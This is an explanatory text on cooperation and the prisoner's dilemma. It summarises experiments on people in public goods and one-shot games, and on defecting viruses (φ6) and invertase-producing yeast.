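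The teams in such experiments often have no history of conflict. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) studied 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. They measured how much fans would give up for a fellow fan, and separately how they would divide money between a fellow fan and a rival. In the game with only the harmful pool, fans contributed more if they were more generous to fellow fans or more biased against rivals, so we can't tell from a contribution in this game which of the two motives a player has.

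In a second experiment, 425 supporters of the two main American parties could choose between the pools. People who were generous to their own side and less biased against the other gave more to the harmless pool, while more biased people gave more to the harmful one. Generosity and bias explained 21% of the variation in contributions to the harmless pool, but only 4% for the harmful pool, even together with age and gender.

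### Public goods at two scales

Players can also belong to a small group inside a larger one and choose which group to help. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) put 120 Japanese students into groups of six, each made up of two groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, every student had 40 points to keep or put into a local pot or a global pot. The experimenters doubled each local pot and split it among that group's three members, and tripled the global pot and split it among all six.

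Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, used a similar game with 366 people. Each player had one token per round, which became 1.5 in the local pot or 1.8 in the global pot. Contributing one unit, instead of keeping it, changes the payoffs as follows:

| | Contributor | Contributor's group of three | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
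| Kitakaji and Inaba, local pot | −0.33 | +1 | +1 |
| Kitakaji and Inaba, global pot | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Gross and colleagues, local pot | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gross and colleagues, global pot | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

In both games, keeping the unit is best for the individual, putting it in the local pot is best for the group of three, and putting it in the global pot is best for all six. In the second game, contributing to the global pot even leaves the contributor's own group slightly worse off than keeping the token would.

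The Japanese students kept 53% of their points and gave 26% to the local pot and 21% to the global pot. In a second version, they could spend points to fine each other, and each point spent took three from the target. They then kept only 25% and gave 31% to the local pot and 44% to the global pot. They mainly fined people who gave little to the global pot, whichever group of three those people belonged to. The extra contributions were worth about 20 points per person per round, but fining used up about 11, and Kitakaji and Inaba found no significant difference in net earnings. They also cite an earlier experiment in which fines did not increase cooperation among inexperienced players, perhaps because the players disagreed about which pot people should contribute to.

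Gross and colleagues used rewards instead of fines. After each round, players saw what one other person had done and could give up one token to give that person three. Contributions to the global pot declined over the rounds when players could meet only members of their own group of three, but rose when they could choose whom to meet, even though they chose someone from the other group only 37% of the time. Members of the other group get nothing from a player's local pot, so they have little reason to reward contributions to it.

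Gross and colleagues used the players' actual choices to estimate that someone who always gave to the global pot would receive 1.3 more in rewards per round than someone who always kept the token. For the local pot, the difference was 1. Contributing cost 0.7 for the global pot and 0.5 for the local one, so the net advantages were 0.6 and 0.5. Giving to the global pot was therefore the best choice for the individual as well as for all six, though only by a small margin.

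The option to invest locally can also reduce global cooperation. In one version of their threshold game, Pilgrim and colleagues divided the six players into two subgroups of three and let them also invest in a local good, which paid each subgroup member 2 coins if at least two of the three invested. Each version had 57 groups and lasted 20 rounds. With the local option, players invested 45% of their coins globally, compared with 68% without it, and groups reached the global threshold in 43% of rounds, compared with 71%.

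Players kept 28% of their coins with the local option and 32% without it, so the local option did not make them noticeably more selfish. It made coordination harder because they had to guess where the others would invest. The local option raised the highest possible average earnings over the 20 rounds from about 47 coins to 60, since four players could invest globally while the other two invested in the same local good, but actual average earnings were 32.4 coins with it and 34.6 without it. When the payment for the global good rose from 2 to 2.5 coins, global investment recovered to 61%, but almost all of the increase came from coins that had previously gone to local goods, and players still kept 27% of their coins.

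## Do people cooperate more when the group has more to gain?

A player who cares only about their own payoff defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however much the pair stands to gain from cooperating. Experimenters test this by paying people money according to the outcome. Many people cooperate anyway, and more do when mutual cooperation pays better. The reason is harder to identify, because changing one payoff usually changes both the joint gain and the temptation to defect.

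### Raising the reward for mutual cooperation

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people at a Californian university each played with an anonymous partner. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R was $3, $4, $5 or $6. Each person played one of these four games, once, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds or build a reputation. Afterwards the players guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points. Another 199 people read the rules and made the same guess without playing.

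| R | Players | Cooperated | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| 4 | 98 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| 5 | 83 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| 6 | 86 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Some of the differences between neighbouring games are small enough to be chance, but the overall rise is too large for that. In every game, cooperators expected more cooperation from others than defectors did. They may have cooperated because they expected others to, or they may have assumed that others were like them. The guesses of non-players, who had no choice of their own to justify, also rose with R.

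### What a higher R changes

Raising R from 3 to 6 increases what a pair gains by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. It also reduces T − R, the amount a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and makes such a defection more harmful to the pair.

| R | Pair's gain from mutual cooperation | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Resulting change in the pair's total | Weight on the partner's payoff needed to cooperate with a cooperator |
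|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | −4 | 1/5 |

With R = 3, defecting on a cooperator raises the pair's total, as in Neill's game between two companies. With R = 6, the game is a donation game (b = 5, c = 1) with 2 added to each payoff. The other three games have the same b and c but a negative interaction term, d, of −1, −2 or −3. Charness and colleagues therefore varied d rather than b, and raising b would have left the gain from defecting at 1.

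Another experiment did vary b. 308 American online workers each received ten cents and could transfer any part of it to a partner. The partner received 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 cents for every cent transferred, depending on the version. Each cent transferred always cost the giver one cent, but the pair's net gain from it rose from 1 cent in the first version to 9 in the last. The average transfer increased by about 0.24 cents for each unit added to the multiplier, or 1.9 cents over the whole range. People respond to the joint gain even when the temptation stays the same, though not very strongly.

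Nearly all of these workers transferred nothing (22%), half (19%) or everything (52%). With a higher multiplier, fewer gave nothing and more gave everything, while the share who gave half did not change noticeably. A player who simply puts some weight on the partner's payoff should give all ten cents or none, because if one cent is worth giving, so are the rest. About a quarter of those who gave half said they wanted to be fair, although giving half does not in general equalise what the two players earn. Others expected their partner to give half, or weren't sure what the partner would do.

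### Risk, temptation and efficiency

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Her three measures express differences between payoffs as percentages:

risk = (P − S)/P

temptation = (T − R)/T

efficiency = (R − P)/R

Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Temptation is the gain from defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating, as a share of the defector's payoff. Efficiency is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, as a share of the mutual-cooperation payoff (R). In the games of Charness and colleagues, raising R from 3 to 6 increases efficiency from 33% to 67% and reduces temptation from 57% to 14%, while risk stays at 50%.

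Mengel found that risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. On an LSE blog, she gives the example of the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If only one steals, that person takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so the risk of splitting is zero, and contestants split surprisingly often. But because P equals S, the game isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma.

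Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed Mengel's 73 games without repeated partners. When they removed seven games that did not satisfy T > R > P > S, the estimated effect of risk fell by almost half. When they also required 2R > T + S, which left 36 games, it nearly disappeared. The effect of efficiency stayed about the same size. An estimate from 36 games is rough, but it suggests that risk matters mainly in games that many authors would not count as standard prisoner's dilemmas.

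Gächter and colleagues then designed eight games in which each measure could change while the other two stayed the same. R was always 500 points, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. They chose S so that the risk was either 55% or 90%. They recruited 162 students and 160 online workers to play all eight games and didn't tell them any results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played just one game each. For each measure, the table gives the average cooperation rate in the four games where it was low and the four where it was high.

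| From low to high | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |
| Temptation | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Risk | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |

Only efficiency had a clear effect in all three groups. Temptation affected people who played all eight games, perhaps because comparing the games helped them notice it. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), an earlier version of the same research, had stressed temptation. The researchers changed their emphasis after adding the experiment in which each person played only once.

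R was constant in these games, so efficiency was higher when mutual defection paid less. People therefore cooperate more when mutual cooperation becomes more attractive or when mutual defection becomes worse.

Measuring in percentages has drawbacks. With a risk of 55%, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 110 points if P is 200 and 220 if P is 400, so the games with low efficiency also had larger losses in points. The larger losses probably don't explain the result, because cooperation barely changed when a lower S increased the loss and P stayed the same. Adding the same amount to every payoff also changes all three measures, even though the differences between payoffs stay the same. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, P is 0 and risk is undefined. Adding 2 to each payoff makes risk 50%, and adding 10 makes it 10%.

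### Total payoff or equal payoffs

When R is the same for both players, raising it increases their total payoff and the payoff of the worse-off player, and keeps their payoffs equal. Any of these effects could be a motive to cooperate. Schneider and Shields (2022) distinguished between these motives in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* by giving the two players different rewards for mutual cooperation. They used the same T, P and S as Charness and colleagues, and 150 students played every game without learning any results between games.

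If a player and a partner each get 4 from mutual cooperation, raising the partner's reward to 6 gives the pair more to gain. A player who cares about the total should then be more willing to cooperate, and a player who dislikes inequality should be less willing. A player who cares about the worse-off of the two should be just as willing as before, because the lower payoff is still 4. Cooperation fell from 37% to 24% when the joint gain grew but all of the increase went to the partner.

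Students who would get 6 themselves also cooperated less when their partner would get 4 instead of 6 (36% compared with 51%). All three motives predict this, but so does fear, since these students expected fewer of their partners to cooperate when the partner's reward was smaller.

In another part of the experiment, the students said what they would do if their partner had already cooperated. Those who would get 6 cooperated 57% of the time, whether the partner would get 6 or 4. Those who would get 4 cooperated about as often when the partner would get 6 (35%) as when both would get 4 (37%). The effect of inequality largely disappeared once the partner's cooperation was certain, so unequal rewards may reduce cooperation partly by making players doubt that the other will cooperate. Schneider and Shields, however, consider dislike of inequality the main motive when players choose at the same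 time.

### Conditional cooperation

The same experiment shows how much a player's choice depends on the partner's. When both players had the same R, the students cooperated at these rates:

| R | Partner's choice unknown | Partner has cooperated | Partner has defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 30% | 6% |
| 4 | 36% | 39% | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 57% | 4% |

Economists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who cooperate if others do and otherwise defect. Their choices depend on what they expect, so a higher R can increase cooperation simply by making them more confident that their partners will cooperate.

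This is only part of the explanation. Cooperation still rose from 30% to 57% when players knew their partner had already cooperated. In the data of Charness and colleagues, each extra dollar of R raised the chance of cooperating by about 12 percentage points overall, but by only 3 among people with the same expectations. The smaller figure may understate the direct effect, because some players probably adjusted their guesses to fit the choice they had just made.

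### Contributions to a public good

In public goods games without fines or communication, people typically contribute around half of their money at first and less in later rounds. Conditional cooperation, in which people match what others contribute, can produce this decline. If three quarters of a group contribute whatever the group averaged in the previous round and the rest keep everything, the average contribution falls by a quarter each round, from 50% in the first round to 16% in the fifth.

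But disappointment with other players can't be the whole reason. Cooperation also tended to fall from one game to the next in Gächter and colleagues' eight-game experiment, where players didn't find out what anyone else had done until the end. The players may have been thinking the game through, or getting tired of being generous.

Raising the marginal return r/N has the same two effects as raising R. If r/N rises from 0.3 to 0.75 in a group of four, the group's gain from a one-unit contribution grows from 0.2 to 2, and the contributor's loss falls from 0.7 to 0.25. People who play several rounds generally contribute more when the return is higher. But *Coopshift* (2026), which compares language models with human players, cites a 2024 experiment by Struwe and colleagues that found no detectable effect when people decided only once.

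Varying group size is a better test of whether the joint gain matters by itself. If each member receives 0.5 for every unit contributed, a contributor loses 0.5 per unit in a group of any size, while the group as a whole gains 1 if it has four members and 19 if it has 40. Experimenters found higher contributions in groups of 40, which suggests that people respond to the benefit for others even when their own loss stays the same.

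### Fines and the group's net payoff

Many experiments let players pay to fine each other after seeing who contributed. Both the fine and the payment to impose it reduce the group's earnings, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. Students in Kitakaji and Inaba's experiment, for example, contributed much more when they could fine each other, but did not earn significantly more.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested fines in a wide range of games with 7,100 online participants. The games had from 2 to 20 players and from 1 to 30 rounds, and they differed in a dozen other features, including the marginal return and whether players could chat. For each version with fines, the researchers ran an otherwise identical version without them. They scored each group's net earnings, E,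 on a common scale:

score = (E − E_D) / (E_C − E_D)

Here E_D is what the group would earn if nobody contributed, and E_C is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything, both without fines or rewards. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and r = 1.6. They earn 80 coins in total if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes everything. If they contribute 73% of their coins, they earn about 115, which gives a score of 0.73. The score always equals the share contributed when nobody fines or rewards anyone.

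| | Contributions without fines | Contributions with fines | Score without fines | Score with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave of games | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave of games | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the first wave, contributions of 80% would have given a score of about 0.80 if fining had cost nothing. The actual score was 0.63, so fining used up about 17% of the potential gain from cooperation, while the extra contributions added only 7%. This comparison is rough because players could also reward each other in some of the games. In the second wave, the net loss was smaller and could be due to chance.

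The effect of fines varied widely around the average. In the second wave, which tested each version several times, fines lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of how fines changed the score. Fines did more good, or less harm, when players could chat, and longer games made fines more effective only when chat was allowed. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what to contribute and whom to fine, and later need fewer fines. A higher marginal return made fines only slightly more effective.

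Surprisingly, the amount a fine took from its target for each coin spent hardly helped to predict the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed an effect, but it predicted the results of new games better than any of 553 human forecasters. The 53 academics among them did no better than the laypeople, and neither group's average forecast was much better than assuming the same result for every game.

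### Stakes, samples and confusion

Schneider and Shields also multiplied all the payoffs by five, so that two cooperators got $20 each instead of $4, and cooperation fell slightly. It fell from 36% to 30% when students did not know their partner's choice, and from 39% to 37% when the partner had already cooperated. This is some evidence against the idea that people are generous only because so little money is at stake, but each student received money for only one of many decisions, and the highest payoff was still $35. Gächter and colleagues cite other experiments in which higher stakes made little difference. These experiments don't show how people would behave if cooperating put their savings at risk.

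Students are not a typical sample. In the eight-game experiment, they cooperated 37% of the time, while online workers cooperated 49% of the time. Efficiency had a positive effect on cooperation in both groups, so the direction of the effect is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact rates. There is less reason to generalise about fines, because Alsobay and colleagues recruited all their participants online and did not compare populations. They also note that earlier research found large differences between societies in how well punishment works.

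A more serious objection is that some cooperators don't understand the game. Gächter and colleagues made players answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before each decision. Still, at least once, 30% of the students cooperated in a low-efficiency game but defected in the matching high-efficiency game. Many of the online workers who played only once seem to have expected their partner to choose whichever option was labeled "A", regardless of the payoffs.

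Random mistakes of this kind would raise the cooperation rate in all games alike, so they can't explain why it rises with R. A systematic mistake could explain it, because a player who treats R as the reward for cooperating, and forgets that it depends on the partner, will cooperate more often when R is higher. But this can't explain the choices of Schneider and Shields's students when the partner had already cooperated, because they would then get R for certain by cooperating and 7 by defecting. Only about 5% of the students cooperated with a partner who had defected, so not many can have been choosing at random. Charness and colleagues also found that students with higher scores on a university entrance test were slightly more likely to cooperate, which would be odd if cooperation were mostly a mistake.

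The objection is stronger for public goods games, which are harder to understand. Many people still contribute when they play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. So some of what people contribute in ordinary games probably doesn't come from generosity, and contributions may decline partly because players work out that keeping their money earns them more. However, contributions usually jump back up when the experimenter announces a new series of rounds, and players who had only learned to keep their money would have no reason to start giving again.

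## What do defectors do to populations of viruses and yeast?

Biologists have looked for the prisoner's dilemma in microbes that use each other's products. Microbes can't misunderstand the rules of a game, and researchers can measure their payoffs as growth rates. Biologists found the dilemma's payoff order in a virus, but yeast has been harder to fit into the game.

### A virus that evolved to defect

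The virus φ6 infects *Pseudomonas* bacteria. When several viruses infect the same cell, they can all use the proteins made from each one's genes. A virus that contributes more of these proteins is a cooperator, and one that contributes less but gets a larger share is a defector.

In the 1990s the biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao tested whether viruses adapt faster when they can exchange genes, which they can only do inside a shared cell. They grew six lines of the virus φ6 from one ancestor for 250 generations. Three lines had five viruses for every bacterium, so most infected cells contained several. The other three had one virus for every 500 bacteria, so nearly every infected cell contained only one. Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024) describe this design in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*. The lines that had evolved in shared cells did well there but poorly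 when each virus had a cell to itself. The other lines improved under both conditions.

In 1999 Turner and Chao showed that the prisoner's dilemma could explain this. They took a virus called φH2 from one of the lines with shared cells and made it compete with the ancestor. They mixed the two in a known ratio, gave them 40 minutes to attach to bacteria, and spread the infected cells over a layer of fresh bacteria. Each infected cell started a plaque, a spot where viruses have killed the bacteria. After a day they collected about 500 plaques and measured the ratio again. The new ratio divided by the old one is φH2's fitness relative to the ancestor. To tell the two apart, they used an ancestor with a mutation that lets it infect a second kind of bacterium, and corrected for the small loss of fitness that mutation causes.

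Turner and Chao repeated this with φH2 making up between 10% and 90% of the viruses at the start. Its relative fitness fell as its share rose, but stayed above 1 throughout. When φH2 is rare, almost every φH2 virus shares its cell with ancestors. They estimated its fitness then as 1.99, by extending the line through their measurements to a share of zero. At a share of 100%, the line gave 1.28. A virus from another of the lineages with shared cells gave almost the same results.

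The figure of 1.28 compares the fitness of φH2 viruses among their own kind with that of the few ancestors left among them, so it gives the ratio P/S but neither payoff by itself. To find P, Turner and Chao let each type attach to separate bacteria and mixed the infected cells only afterwards, so that no cell contained both types. With no ancestors to exploit, φH2 had a fitness of 0.83 (standard error 0.05). Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives 0.65 for S.

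| Payoff | Situation | Value | How Turner and Chao got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | φH2 among ancestors | 1.99 | Line extended to a φH2 share of 0% |
| R | Ancestor among ancestors | 1 | Set as the unit |
| P | φH2 among φH2 | 0.83 | Separate attachment |
| S | Ancestor among φH2 | 0.65 | 0.83 divided by 1.28 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. φH2 does better than the ancestor whatever the proportion of each, so it spreads until no ancestors are left, and the population's fitness falls from 1 to 0.83.

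Defection did not evolve in the lines where each virus had its own cell. Everything a virus produces there benefits its own offspring, so the relatedness r in Hamilton's rule is close to 1. Turner and Chao attribute the spread of φH2 to the mixing of unrelated viruses in shared cells.

### Does a mixed pair produce more?

Two ancestors have a combined payoff of 2, two φH2 viruses have 1.66, and one of each has 2.64. So T + S is greater than 2R, as in the game between two companies that take turns. The average payoff would peak at 1.13 with about 60% cooperators, according to the earlier formula for the best share of cooperators. It would pass through this peak before falling to 0.83.

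A cell with one virus of each type may not produce more viruses than a cell with two ancestral viruses. The assay measures how the ratio between the types changes, but not how many viruses a mixed cell releases. It also covers more than one infection, because viruses from the first cell infect its neighbours in the plaque. In the evolution experiment, one round of plating amounted to about five generations. A fitness of 1.99 can therefore build up from a much smaller advantage in each infection.

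T and S also come from different kinds of cell. According to Turner and Chao (2024), in *Microbe Profile*, at most two or three viruses can infect the same cell. Suppose a cell holds three and always yields 3 units of offspring. A φH2 virus with two ancestors might get 1.99 and leave them 1.01 between them. An ancestor with two φH2 viruses might get 0.65 and leave them 2.35. No mixed cell yields more than a cell of ancestors, but T + S is still 2.64. The matrix describes which type spreads, and the measured 0.83 shows that φH2 does worse without ancestors, but T + S does not measure what a mixed pair produces.

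Some viruses are more extreme defectors that have lost most of their genes and reproduce only in cells that also contain a complete virus. They often copy themselves faster because they are shorter. A population of only these viruses has a fitness of zero, so P is lower than S and a few complete viruses can always spread among them. The two types then coexist, as in the snowdrift game. Turner and Chao report that φ6 did not evolve such extreme parasites, possibly because so few viruses can share a cell.

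### How the viruses' payoffs changed

The payoffs in φ6 can change as the competing viruses evolve. The follow-up study *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003) grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions, in which viruses did not share cells with other types. It then made the resulting cooperators compete with selfish viruses. This time the measurements predicted that the two types would coexist.

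For this to happen, a cooperator among defectors must do better than defectors do among themselves, so S must be greater than P. In the 1999 matrix, S was 0.65 and P was 0.83. If clonal evolution made a cooperator more than 28% more productive in every kind of cell, and φH2's payoffs stayed the same, S would rise above P while T was still greater than R. Cooperators and defectors would then both persist, so the "escape" in the title refers only to the cooperators avoiding extinction.

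Biologists still don't know exactly how φH2 gains its advantage. One possibility was that it produced fewer offspring in exchange for reproducing faster. Dennehy and Turner (2004), in *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, tested this by following infections with φH2 alone. It released fewer offspring per cell than the ancestor, as the low value of P would suggest, but it also took much longer to release them. They therefore suspect that φH2 interferes with its competitors, perhaps by getting its genes packed into new virus particles ahead of theirs.

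A φ6 particle forms when three pieces of RNA enter an empty protein shell. If φH2 makes fewer shells but its RNA enters them more readily, it would do badly alone in a cell but well in one where an ancestor supplies shells. Singhal and colleagues report preliminary evidence that one evolved piece of RNA, the medium-sized one, is enough to cause φH2's poor performance when alone. Researchers have not yet shown that the same piece also causes its advantage in shared cells. φH2's payoffs justify calling it a defector, but this explanation for them is still a hypothesis.

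Defecting viruses may also differ in how much fitness they lose. Singhal and colleagues mention later work in which the lines had evolved for 300 generations. Viruses picked from the two kinds of line did equally well when they had cells to themselves. The fitness of 0.83 therefore describes φH2, and other viruses that evolved in shared cells may have lost less fitness or none.

### Yeast that shares its sugar

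Most strains of baker's yeast secrete an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. Cells grow better on these simpler sugars, but most of the sugar drifts away from the cell that released it, so a cell that makes no invertase can eat it too. Biologists have long called the producers cooperators and the non-producers cheats.

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, first checked whether the names "cheat" and "co-operator" fit yeast. They compared a strain that produces invertase with a copy that lacked the invertase gene. To measure how production affects a cell's fitness, they grew the two together on a small supply of glucose, which makes producers secrete invertase even though there is no sucrose for it to split. The non-producers had a 4% higher fitness. To measure the benefit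 of production, they grew each strain separately on sucrose. Producers multiplied at 0.56 doublings an hour and non-producers at 0.46. Making invertase therefore lowers a cell's fitness relative to non-producers, but a group in which every cell makes it grows about 20% faster than a group in which none does.

This shows only that full cooperation beats full defection. As with the payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0, a mixture of the two could still do best. MacLean and colleagues started colonies with different proportions of producers, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and counted the cells once all the sugar was gone. The final population was largest in colonies that contained both producers and non-producers.

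They used a detailed model of yeast metabolism to find out why. One cause is that yeast uses glucose wastefully when it is abundant. If every cell makes invertase, the sucrose turns into glucose very quickly, and the cells consume it fast and grow less per molecule. If a fifth of the cells are non-producers, the glucose peak is lower and lasts longer, so the same amount of sucrose feeds more cells. But with too few producers, most cells have to take up sucrose directly, which is also inefficient.

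Another cause is that producers adjust their invertase output to glucose rather than to the amount of sucrose left. Low to moderate glucose makes them secrete invertase, so they keep making it after the sucrose has run out, when it slows their growth and benefits no cell. MacLean and colleagues compare this to shovelling snow after the road is clear.

In the model, the cells also had to be imperfectly mixed. Producers next to other producers are exposed to the worst of the glucose peak. A population of only producers became the largest again after any one of three changes to the model: removing the wasteful use of glucose, matching invertase to sucrose, or mixing the cells completely.

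Experiments could test two of these predictions. Yeast wastes little glucose when sugar is very scarce, and the advantage of mixtures disappeared as predicted at 0.01% sucrose, though not at 0.1%. It also disappeared in well-shaken flasks, where the cells could not form neighbourhoods. There was no practical way to make yeast match its invertase to the available sucrose, so the evidence for that cause comes only from the model.

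These results imply that T + S is greater than 2R. However, MacLean and colleagues warn that a fixed payoff matrix is too crude for this system, because costs and benefits both change with the proportion of producers and over time.

### The stable mixture and the best mixture

Producers did better than non-producers when rare and worse when common, so the two types should settle into a stable mixture. From their measurements, MacLean and colleagues estimated that producers would make up about 38% of this mixture in the better-mixed colonies and 46% in the poorly mixed ones. Their model predicted that a population with this mixture would be larger than one of producers alone.

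But a different proportion gave the largest population. Competition between cells therefore leaves the group better off than full cooperation would, but not as well off as it could be. The conflict between cell and group is milder than the conflict in φ6, where defectors completely replace their ancestors.

These results make it hard to call a strain a "cooperator" in every colony. Adding a producer to a colony of non-producers helps the others, but adding one to a colony that already has many producers reduces the final population. MacLean and colleagues doubt that invertase production should be called cooperation in the second case.

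### Differences in growth outside the game

The yeast experiments also bear on Tarnita and Traulsen's objection that the replicator equation ignores differences in growth outside the game. As an alternative, they propose the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species and which track the number of individuals of each type.

Let n_C and n_D be the numbers of cooperators and defectors, and g_C and g_D their intrinsic growth rates. With T, R, P and S as the effects that individuals have on each other's growth, the equations are

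dn_C/dt = n_C(g_C + R n_C + S n_D)

dn_D/dt = n_D(g_D + T n_C + P n_D)

The expressions in brackets are the growth rates per individual. The cooperators' share x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between these two growth rates:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g_C − g_D + (R − T)n_C + (S − P)n_D]

If N is the total population, n_C is Nx and n_D is N(1 − x). Substituting these and taking N outside the brackets gives

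dx/dt = N x(1 − x)[(g_C − g_D)/N + f_C − f_D]

Here f_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and f_D = Tx + P(1 − x) are the average payoffs from the game. Without the term (g_C − g_D)/N, this is the replicator equation, except that the factor N changes its speed. The extra term is zero if both types have the same intrinsic growth rate, and it approaches zero if the population grows without limit. In a population that levels off, it can outweigh the difference in payoffs. Its size depends on N, so the payoffs and the share of cooperators are no longer enough to predict what happens next.

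In their example of coexistence, T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5. Most of the numbers are negative because individuals compete for limited resources. If g_D is 1, defectors by themselves level off at N = 0.25 (in whatever unit the population is measured), where 1 − 4N is zero. A rare cooperator among them gets 1 less than they do from the game, since S − P = −1. The extra term, (g_C − 1)/0.25, more than makes up for this if g_C is above 1.25, so cooperators can invade if their intrinsic growth rate is more than 25% higher than the defectors'. Defectors can also invade a population of cooperators, so the two types coexist.

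At g_C = 1.5, the extra growth rate saves cooperators from extinction, and they make up 18% of the mixture. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that such a population isn't in a dilemma, and that it would be misleading to keep calling the types cooperators and defectors. But this example still has a conflict between levels, because cooperators alone would reach a population of 0.5, and the total falls to 0.32 once defectors invade.

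Tarnita and Traulsen's main real example is invertase production in yeast. Experimenters expected non-producers to drive out producers in a well-mixed culture, as the replicator equation predicts for a prisoner's dilemma, but the two coexisted. An important reason is that producers keep about 1% of the glucose they release, which gives them a considerable advantage over non-producers when producers are rare and sucrose is the only food. Tarnita and Traulsen think the result is puzzling only to someone who started from the wrong equation.

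Game theory can also describe the same facts if we count the glucose that a producer keeps as part of its payoff. S is then greater than P, which makes this a snowdrift game, as other biologists have described it. A 1% share of the glucose can cover a 4% cost if the first bit of glucose is worth far more to a starving cell than the same amount later, which is probably true. This description also predicts coexistence, but with fixed payoffs it can't show how the outcome depends on population size.

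The objection is weaker for φ6. Turner and Chao measured φH2's relative fitness at several proportions instead of inferring it from a matrix, so their measurements already included any difference in growth outside the game. Their prediction that φH2 would take over doesn't depend on the source of its advantage. The objection does affect the explanation, because part of φH2's poor performance when grown alone could have nothing to do with shared products.

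### Wild yeast

The non-producers in these experiments are laboratory strains without a working invertase gene. Whether such cheats also exist in nature matters for the claim that invertase production evolved as cooperation. An earlier survey found 11 non-producers among 91 strains of baker's yeast, and biologists including Duncan Greig took this as a sign that cheats occur naturally.

In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) tested this idea against a simpler one, that strains differ because some live where sucrose is plentiful and others where it is scarce. Non-producers should occur in the same habitat as producers if they live off them, but each habitat should have only one type if yeast merely adapts to the local sucrose supply. Baker's yeast is a poor test because people have moved and bred it for thousands of years, so most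 of the strains came from a wild relative that lives on trees. The sample included 65 strains of the wild species from oaks, 15 from maples, and 30 strains of baker's yeast from natural sources.

All 110 strains produced invertase, and each produced more than the laboratory strain that researchers use as the standard cooperator. If the strains were independent samples, non-producers are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of the population sampled. Seven of the 11 non-producers in the earlier survey came from olive processing or human faeces, where there is little sucrose. Two came from wine, which also contained many producers, so cheating may occur in habitats that people have created.

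Bozdag and Greig conclude that earlier authors, including Greig, misread the evidence for cheating in nature. They note that their own sample varied too little to settle the question. The only strains with extra invertase genes were three close relatives from a sugary palm nectar. This pattern fits adaptation to sucrose but could also be chance.

Bozdag and Greig use a stricter definition of cooperation than the one in this game. They call a trait cooperative only if it evolved because it benefits others. Squirrels, for example, bury nuts that other animals often eat, but nobody concludes that burying nuts evolved to feed those animals. By this standard, yeast that produce invertase can have the payoffs of cooperators in the laboratory even if invertase production isn't a cooperative trait. The survey doesn't rule out that the trait is cooperative, because it could have evolved to benefit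 neighbours even if no cheats exist today. But Bozdag and Greig wouldn't call it cooperative until biologists have rejected simpler explanations.

### Producers that keep more

Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, let producers and non-producers evolve together. They started six cultures with equal numbers of both in 0.2% sucrose, and moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh sucrose every day. After one day, only about 30% of the cells were producers, but after 200 generations, producers made up about 70% of the cells in each of the six cultures. Cultures that received glucose, fructose or both instead of sucrose showed no comparable trend.

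The evolved producers grew no faster alone than their ancestors had. But when Raj and Saini mixed them in equal numbers with the original non-producers, they made up about half of the cells after a day, instead of 30%. The non-producers had not improved against the original producers. In all six cultures, the evolved producers had extra copies of genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Finding this in six separate cultures is strong evidence that the transporters matter. Three cultures also had extra copies of the invertase gene. Raj and Saini infer that the evolved producers capture more of the sugar they release before it drifts away, but they did not measure how much sugar each cell kept.

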